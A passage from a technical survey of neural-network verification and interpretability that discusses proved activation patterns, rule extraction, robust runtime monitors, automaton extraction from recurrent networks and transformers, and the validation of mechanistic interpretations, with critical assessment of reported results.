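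When a pattern covers too many inputs for a proof that it implies a class, one can restrict the claim to inputs that follow the pattern and lie within ε of a known image. Geng and colleagues tried this on seven MNIST images for which the competition's tools had found counterexamples. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the restricted claim for all seven at ε = 0.05 and for six at ε = 0.3. The network still misclassifies the known counterexamples, but the claim excludes them because they do not follow the pattern. The proof therefore protects a deployed system only if a monitor rejects every input that does not follow the pattern.

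The results for CIFAR-10 are weaker. In a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons, no usable pattern existed at δ = 1.00. With δ = 0.90 and ε = 0.12, Marabou proved the restricted claim for three of seven images, checking only one wrong class for each. Geng and colleagues do not report how many CIFAR-10 test images follow these patterns. On MNIST, only about 8% of test images followed the patterns at δ = 0.90.

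### Freeing neurons that the proof does not need

A pattern built by counting fixes every neuron that behaves consistently, whether or not that neuron affects the class. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for minimal patterns, which no longer imply the class if any other neuron is freed. Freeing a neuron can only enlarge the region, so a minimal pattern covers at least as many inputs as the pattern it came from.

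A network can have several minimal patterns. In the small classifier, the input (1, −1) switches a and q off and b and p on. Freeing p and q first leaves "a off, b on". Freeing a as well would admit (4, 3), and freeing b instead would admit (−1, 0), where the scores tie. But after freeing a and b first, one can also free q, which leaves only "p on". This pattern covers every input of class 1, but it is less informative because it only restates how the network decides.

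The paper has three algorithms:

- Coarsen frees one neuron at a time and calls the verification tool. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, it fixes the neuron again.
- StochCoarsen frees a random subset of neurons in each round and keeps the result if the proof succeeds. It adjusts the size of the subset so that about 37% of attempts should succeed.
- OptAdvPrune attacks the network first. It keeps the neurons whose state in a misclassified image differs from the class's pattern, since fixing those neurons excludes the image. It calls the verification tool only at the end.

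The table gives results for one class of a breast-cancer classifier with 128 neurons and for the digit 0 in an MNIST network with 1,024:

| Pattern | Cancer: neurons fixed | Calls | Test cases covered | MNIST: neurons fixed | Calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 102 | 1 | 81% | 751 | 1 | 72% |
| Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95% | 480 | 751 | 99% |
| StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92% | 532 | 33 | 93% |
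| OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89% | 618 | 15 | 81% |

Coarsen's patterns for the digits 1 and 4 needed 491 and 506 neurons. StochCoarsen is the best compromise on MNIST because it makes about 4% as many calls as Coarsen and needs 11% more neurons for the digit 0. OptAdvPrune is meant to find every neuron that a minimal pattern could need, but on the cancer network it found only 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern, so the final proof is necessary.

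The gain in coverage is somewhat uncertain because the two papers report different coverage for the original patterns. The 2022 paper reports 79% of the zeros and 84% of the ones, while the 2024 paper gives 72% and 70% for what it describes as the same patterns. The 2024 paper also estimates that Coarsen enlarged the region for the digit 0 by a factor of 10^8, which in a space of 784 pixels corresponds to widening each pixel's range by about 2.4%. The share of test images covered is easier to interpret than this increase in volume.

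This kind of proof is not feasible for VGG-19, a large network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Geng and colleagues used OptAdvPrune to estimate patterns in its fully connected layers for five classes, and these covered between 23% and 41% of the test images. They created 100 misclassified versions of each image they tested, and none followed the pattern. This is encouraging, but the attacks were designed only to change the class, and an attacker who knew about the pattern could also try to preserve it.

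### Rules from decision trees

Counting produces one pattern per class, whereas a decision tree can find several, each for a different group of inputs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that records a layer's activations for many inputs and trains a tree to predict the network's class from them. Each branching point tests whether one neuron is on or off, or compares its activation with a threshold. A path that leads to only one class becomes a rule, and its support is the number of recorded inputs that follow it.

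Prophecy passes the rule with the highest support to Marabou. The tool limits each pixel and each activation to the range seen among the recorded inputs that follow the rule, so the proof does not cover the whole input space. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the claim to the activations of one recorded input and, if that also fails, to that input alone. This last step always succeeds, but running the network once on that input would give the same information.

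On an MNIST network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule covers 78% of the fives in the test data. It applies to a layer of ten neurons, which are evidently the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to exceed about 2,203 and every other score except the one for 9 to be lower than that, so the rule's own limits exclude eight of the nine other digits. A rule for the digit 2, in an earlier layer of 32 neurons, is a better test. After 20 minutes, Marabou had excluded six of the nine wrong classes and run out of time on the other three. The rule covered 18% of the twos in the test data, and about 5% of the images that satisfied it were exceptions.

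Rules can also divide a long proof into shorter ones. To show that every input in a set A leads to an output B, one can prove that A implies a pattern at a middle layer and that the pattern implies B. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* applies this to a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, using Reluplex. One property took 7 minutes instead of 31. For two others, no single pattern covered the whole input set, so the program proved the covered part and divided up the rest. For one of these, the original proof took about five hours, and the longest job in the divided proof took an hour and a half. For the other, the original proof had not finished after 12 hours, and the longest job took two hours and ten minutes. Many jobs ran in parallel, so these figures overstate the reduction in computation. The winning tool of 2026 settles queries on such networks in seconds, so the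 method is less needed there.

The same study used proved patterns as explanations by turning 3,600 of them into boxes that an engineer can read. In one box, the network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, with further limits on angles and speeds. This box fixes the other aircraft's speed and heading at single values, so it has no width in two of its five dimensions. Domain experts confirmed that some of the properties found this way were valid and new to them.

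Some uses do not need a proof. In the MNIST test where the program skipped the later layers whenever a rule matched, the rules were unproved but at least 98% accurate on separate data. They cut the running time by 22% but lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, whereas proved rules would never have changed the network's answer.

For run-time monitoring, Prophecy learns rules that predict whether the network's answer is right. It counts how many rules of each kind an input satisfies across the layers, then reports "correct", "incorrect" or, for a tie, "uncertain". Marabou cannot prove these rules, because the network does not contain the true class of an unseen input. The rules depend entirely on data. Gopinath and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, which was classifying images as cars or trucks. The rule for right answers had no exceptions in the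 training data, but on test images it was correct only 67% of the time. The reported percentages imply that the test set contained 100 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so calling every answer right would also have been correct 67% of the time. With 263,168 activations recorded per image and about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find a perfect rule by chance.

### Monitors that ignore small changes

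Proofs can also reduce a monitor's false alarms. A slight change in lighting may switch a neuron from on to off and produce a pattern the monitor has never stored. Chih-Hong Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* builds a tolerance for such changes into the stored patterns.

For each training input, the program allows every input value to change by up to Δ and calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each monitored neuron, here with intervals. It then stores:

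- "on" if l is above the neuron's threshold;
- "off" if u is at or below the threshold;
- "either" if the threshold lies between them.

A box monitor works in the same way, except that the box grows to include l and u. This method lets a neuron switch state only if a small change might cause it to, whereas the original method of enlarging a pattern set by Hamming distance lets any neuron switch.

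For the toy network with training input (0.5, 0.3) and Δ = 0.15, the sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the first neuron stays on. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so the second neuron may be in either state. An ordinary monitor built from this input would reject (0.4, 0.42) because that point switches the second neuron off, but the robust monitor accepts it.

A warning from the monitor guarantees that no training input lies within Δ of the current input in every dimension. The converse does not hold, since an input far from all the training data may still produce a stored pattern. Each "either" doubles the number of accepted patterns, and loose bounds produce more "either" entries. Interval bounds loosen with depth, which is a reason to apply Δ at a later layer.

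Cheng tested the method on a network that plans a path for a vehicle on a laboratory race track. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but the paper gives no detection rates, so the size of any increase in missed detections is unknown. Some other monitors in the test raised no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning.

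The guarantee covers only the alarm, not the network's answer. If a change smaller than Δ causes a misclassification, this monitor may not raise an alarm. Ruling that out would also require a proof that the network is robust around each training input for the same Δ.

### Which inputs a proved pattern covers

A proof is of little use if hardly any real inputs follow the pattern. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* lists 22 MNIST patterns that fix neurons from the first layer onwards, and five of them cover only one or two of the 60,000 training images. Patterns restricted to a single layer cover at least 3,000 images each. The minimal patterns from 2024 cover almost every test image of their digit, so low coverage is a problem with particular patterns rather than with the approach. But the test images come from the same collection as the training images, and a pattern's coverage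 depends on which inputs the network receives. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that most attempts to define correctness depend on this too.

High coverage also conflicts with the pattern's use as a monitor. With δ = 0.99, a monitor that accepted only inputs following the predicted digit's pattern would reject roughly a fifth of ordinary digits. Minimal patterns largely remove these false alarms by no longer constraining neurons that do not affect the class, but a novel input might have been detectable in exactly those neurons. A picture of a shoe could follow the pattern for 1, and the network would then provably classify it as a 1. Neither paper by Geng's group measures how often this happens. One could prove the class with a minimal pattern and monitor for novelty with the original, larger set of neurons, but the original false alarms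 would return.

The proof guarantees which class the network outputs, even when that class is wrong. In the 2019 study, the network classified an image of a 1 as a 2, and the program used that image's pattern to derive a box of similar images that receive the same wrong class. At run time, the network has already computed its class, so finding a proved pattern adds no evidence that the class is right. *Prophecy*'s data-based rules address correctness, but without a guarantee. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which also derives rules from activations, acknowledges that its chosen neurons sometimes respond to inputs of other classes.

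Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. In their 2022 paper, Geng and colleagues show MNIST test images that follow the pattern of a digit other than their label, and argue that a person would often agree with the network. A proved pattern can therefore help find doubtful labels, but someone still has to look at each image to decide whether the label or the network is wrong.

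## When an abstract model is faithful enough to replace the network

A proved activation pattern guarantees the network's output, but finding the pattern still requires running the network. An abstract model that replaces the network has to give good answers on its own. The usual evidence for this is its agreement with the network on test data.

Whether that evidence is enough depends on what happens to the network. If engineers discard it and care only about the task, they can judge the abstract model by its accuracy. If they keep using the network and use the abstract model to prove or explain something about it, the proof or explanation may be wrong for each input on which the two disagree. Fidelity also matters when engineers have already tested a larger system with the original network inside it, because a replacement that answers differently, even correctly, makes the system do something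 they have not tested.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Suppose two models each label 95 of 100 images correctly. If both give the same wrong labels to images 1 to 5, their fidelity is 100%. If one is wrong on images 1 to 5 and the other on images 6 to 10, they disagree on ten images and their fidelity is 90%. In general, models with accuracies a and b can disagree on up to a fraction (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs.

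A more accurate abstract model can be less faithful to the network. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) extracted some automata that classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. Such an automaton describes its network poorly on those strings because it doesn't reproduce some of the network's errors.

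If an abstract model agrees with the network on n random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 3/n of all inputs from the same source. For n = 10,000, that limit is 0.03%, or 300 in a million. This limit does not apply to inputs from another source or inputs that an attacker chooses. Those require a bound that holds over a whole region of inputs, and the bounds available for LiNNA's reduced networks are too loose to be useful for deep networks.

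### Kolen's objection to extracted automata

Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network requires dividing the network's possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state. Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the automaton can reflect the choice of regions more than the network.

By the standard definition, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, and nearby hidden states can fail this test. One of Kolen's examples repeatedly doubles a number and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The output is A below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. Starting from 0.1 or 0.101 gives the same outputs for seven doublings, but the eighth gives 0.6 and 0.856, so one output is B and the other C. An automaton that put both starting numbers in one state would appear to choose between B and C at random, although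 the rule is deterministic. Making each state cover a smaller region only delays the problem. Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden neurons, where a thousand starting points in a ball of radius 0.01 had spread across the network's whole range after 50 steps.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a turning wheel. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. The sequences from all possible speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because it would have to keep track of runs of any length. A machine with a stack for memory can recognise it. But if the observer divides the circle into three regions, even a stack is not enough. The wheel has not changed, so the extra complexity comes from how the observer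 divided the circle.

The wheel is only a limited warning about a single trained network, because at one fixed speed the two-region observer records at most three different sequences per turn, which a finite automaton can recognise. Kolen also accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter if an engineer trains the network only to find an automaton and then discards the network.

### Replies to the objection

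Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996) proves that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the smallest automaton for that computation. The hidden-state space of such a network therefore contains real regions that correspond to the automaton's states. But the theorem applies only if the network performs a finite-state computation, and whether it does is usually what one wants to know.

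To test the objection, Wang and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s, such as "no three 0s in a row". The correct automata have three to six states. Starting the networks from different random hidden states made very little difference to the extracted automata. The number of clusters mattered more, since too few clusters can merge states that behave differently.

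This is good evidence that sensitivity to the starting state need not ruin extraction, but a small correct automaton existed in every case. Wang and colleagues later found that, for most types of recurrent network, extraction worked less well as the grammar became more complex (*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2018). Merrill and Tsilivis used a different method to obtain faithful automata for all seven grammars (*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, 2022). For film reviews, where nobody knows the correct automaton, Dong and colleagues let the user set the desired fidelity and choose the number of clusters to match. The division into clusters then serves a stated goal, but the evidence for fidelity is still the automaton's agreement with the network on data.

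*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from queries about the class of particular strings and about whether a proposed automaton is correct. The program answers the first kind of query by running the network, and the second by comparing the proposed automaton with a division of the network's hidden states into regions. It starts with all the hidden states in one large region and divides them further as it runs, so the regions aren't fixed in advance.

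Suppose the proposed automaton accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It rejects the string 1 and accepts 11, but the network's hidden states for both strings fall in the same region. The program runs the network on both strings. If the network also rejects 1 and accepts 11, the region is too coarse and the program splits it. If the network accepts 1, the automaton is wrong and L* corrects it.

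Every state of the final automaton therefore has concrete strings that justify it, which is the best available answer to Kolen's worry about arbitrary divisions. This still doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, because the automaton and the regions can match while both differ from the network. For some networks the automaton also grows past 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues stop at a time or size limit.

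Their method also showed that some networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test data had not learned the intended language. It quickly produced strings that these networks misclassified.

### Testing whether a transformer matches an automaton

In October 2026, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, extended this approach to a very restricted transformer, with one attention layer and a single number as output. They approximate it by a weighted automaton, which computes a number for each string by multiplying one matrix per token. The conversion has three steps:

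1. Rewrite attention as a recurrent calculation. Attention outputs a weighted average, so a program can read the tokens in order and update the average as it goes.
2. Build a table with a row for every string p and a column for every string s of up to θ tokens. Each entry is the model's output on p followed by s.
3. Approximate the table by one of low rank r, meaning that r rows are enough to produce all the others by scaling and adding. The automaton's matrices, with r states, follow from this approximation.

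For example, suppose the only token is "a" and a string of n tokens has probability (1/2)^(n+1). The top row of the table begins 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and the next begins 1/4, 1/8, 1/16. Each row is half the one above, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough. At each step the automaton adds another "a" with probability 1/2 and stops with probability 1/2.

If the table has rank exactly r, the automaton matches the model on every string of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, the error depends on how well the low-rank table fits the original. A guarantee for all strings also requires longer strings to be rare.

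As printed, the recurrent calculation divides by the total weight twice. It also uses the last token's query from the start, before a network that reads in order would have received that token. One can fix the first problem by dropping the extra division and the second by keeping a separate average for each possible last token, though this makes the state much larger. Neither problem affects the table, since one can fill it by running the transformer itself.

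The paper's other contribution is an identity test, which compares the strings a model generates with those an automaton would generate. If P and Q are the two probability distributions, their distance is

‖P − Q‖ = sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all strings x

The test sets a length limit θ so that strings longer than θ have total probability below ε/3 under the automaton. It draws strings from the model and rejects if a fraction greater than ε/3 of them are longer than θ. Otherwise, it applies an existing statistical test to the shorter strings. Since it needs only the model's outputs, one could in principle use it on a model whose weights are secret.

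According to the theorem as stated, the test accepts every distance below ε and rejects every distance above it, with high probability. But no finite sample can separate distances just below ε from those just above it, and the existing test that the theorem relies on only separates distances below ε/3 from those above ε. Once the long strings are included again, acceptance supports the conclusion that the distance is at most about 5ε/3.

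The model can still fail in rare cases when its distance from the automaton is small. At a distance of 0.1, the probabilities they assign to any set of strings can differ by up to 0.05, so the model could produce a forbidden string in up to 5% of its outputs even if the automaton never produces one. An accepted test is therefore evidence about typical outputs, and is much weaker than a sound proof that forbidden strings never occur.

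The method is still far from handling full language models. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, and both the table and the required sample grow with the number of possible strings. Agarwal and colleagues describe this exponential growth as a fundamental barrier. Real transformers also have many layers and use token positions, and they have not yet run the method on one.

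### Checking the steps as well as the output

Two models can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network's computation into steps a person can understand. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging such interpretations by axioms drawn from abstract interpretation.

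They treat the interpretation as a program and divide it into the same number of steps as the network. For each step i, a function α_i turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and γ_i turns symbols back into activations. There are four main axioms:

| What one compares | Program performs only step i | Program performs all steps up to i |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state after step i | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
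| Network's final output | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Write N_i(x) for the network's activations after i steps and h_i for the program's step i. Component equivalence requires

α_i(N_i(x)) = h_i(α_(i−1)(N_(i−1)(x)))

For prefix equivalence, the right-hand side is instead the result of running the program from the beginning. To check the replaceability axioms, we use γ_i to put the program's result back into the network, run the remaining layers and compare the final output with the original output.

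Each equation has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a chosen source. Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors can add up. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input. The two translations in the axioms come from abstract interpretation, but the axioms don't provide its soundness guarantee, because they allow exceptions and are checked on samples.

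Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer for 2-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as (x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2). Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

They interpret the network's first block as reading the clauses, and 34 of the 512 hidden neurons in the second block as evaluating the formula under different assignments of true and false. In this interpretation, the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly on. The simpler description of the neurons gives each one a list of assignments, and the neuron is on if any assignment in its list satisfies the formula. The other description uses a decision tree for each neuron, because some satisfying assignments make certain neurons less active.

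The table gives upper limits, at 95% confidence, on how often each check fails:

| Check | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses read by the first block | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Output after replacing the first block | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| On/off states of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Output after replacing everything up to those neurons | 0.29% | 1.3% |

The simple lists reproduce the network's output better than the trees do, so they are the better choice for replacing the network. The trees are better for explaining it because they describe the neurons more accurately, though even they get at least one neuron wrong on nearly a fifth of the formulas.

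Comparing outputs alone would not reveal this. The network is correct on about 99.76% of formulas, so an ordinary 2-SAT solver written by someone who had never seen the network would agree with it about that often. By that measure, the solver would be at least as good an "interpretation" as either version.

The results also depend on how the analyst translates between activations and symbols, which is close to Kolen's complaint. The clause check treats "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" as the same. If order counts, the check fails on up to 85% of formulas. In a second case study, of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, one step failed on essentially every input. Ignoring differences that have no later effect is reasonable, but it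 makes the internal checks less demanding, and ε is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the analyst counted as equal.

They also propose a much stricter axiom, which they leave for future work. It requires that compiling the readable program back into a network reproduce the original network, including its weights.

### From single inputs to neighbourhoods

Many interpretability findings come from observing a network on particular inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, from September 2026, examines whether such a finding still holds when the internal representation of the text changes slightly. It applies set-based bounds to attention heads to check whether a head keeps giving the most weight to the same tokens, whether chosen tokens keep a minimum share of the weight, and how concentrated the weights remain.

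Like Vertex-Softmax, the method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose token 1 has a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, token 2 between 0.2 and 0.5, and token 3 between 0.1 and 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow tokens 1 and 2 to tie at 0.5. But since token 1 has at least 0.5 and token 3 at least 0.1, token 2 has at most 0.4, so token 1 always has the largest weight.

Earlier research identified heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. In 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 0.10 showed the expected attention in all 60 and head 0.1 in 36. When every number in the representation could change by up to 0.0005, the most-attended token provably stayed the same in all 60 sentences for head 0.10, but in only one for head 0.1. At 0.002, the method could not prove this for either head in any sentence.

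Loose bounds probably explain little of this difference. In a broader test on the same layer, the method certified 70% of cases, and an attack failed to break 73%. The gap was much larger in the next layer, where the method certified 48% and the attack failed to break 78%, and the bounds there are based on sampled estimates.

The neighbourhoods are also too small to cover changing even one word, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The same method can start from a set that encloses five paraphrases of a sentence, which gives a result closer to what a user would want to know. So far this has been tried only on BERT-tiny, a very small language model.

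An attention head can be stable without being important. In a model with two heads and 1,218 parameters, the head with more stable attention contributed less because the task required attention to change with the input. Removing that head left an average accuracy under attack of 84.5% over 20 training runs, compared with 78.5% when the usual gradient measure was used to choose which head to remove.

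### Programs that need no separate abstraction

One can avoid the question of fidelity by making the readable model the one that does the work. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, learn programs in C-RASP, a small language that researchers designed to capture what transformers can compute. Its programs count symbols and compare the counts. This one recognises balanced brackets:

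- L is the number of "[" so far.
- R is the number of "]" so far.
- V is true if L < R.
- D is true if V has never been true and L = R.

The program accepts a string if D is true at the end. For "[]][", L and R are both 2 at the end, but V was true after the third symbol, so the program rejects the string.

Jiang and colleagues learn such programs directly from labelled strings, without training a transformer. The search makes small random changes to a program and usually keeps those that reduce errors or make it shorter. They then translate the program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and use Kind2, an existing verification tool. Kind2 can prove that two programs accept the same strings at every length, or return a string on which they differ. The search then resumes with that string added to its examples.

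Programs built from examples alone classified every test string correctly for 14 of the 18 test languages. One of those 14 programs got some of its training strings wrong, so its perfect test score was luck. The program for balanced brackets was right on 99.5% of test strings. With a correct program as the specification and Kind2 checking each attempt, the search took 21 rounds to find a program that was provably right on all strings. This loop succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages within the 300-second time limit. With only examples and a partial specification, it succeeded for 11.

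Here the program that Kind2 checks is the program that runs, so there is no gap between the model and its abstraction. But C-RASP cannot express some very simple rules, such as whether a string has an even number of a's, and Kind2 cannot settle every question about C-RASP programs, because the general problem is undecidable. The programs also do not explain any existing transformer, and an engineer who replaced a trained transformer with one of them would again have to show that the two agree.
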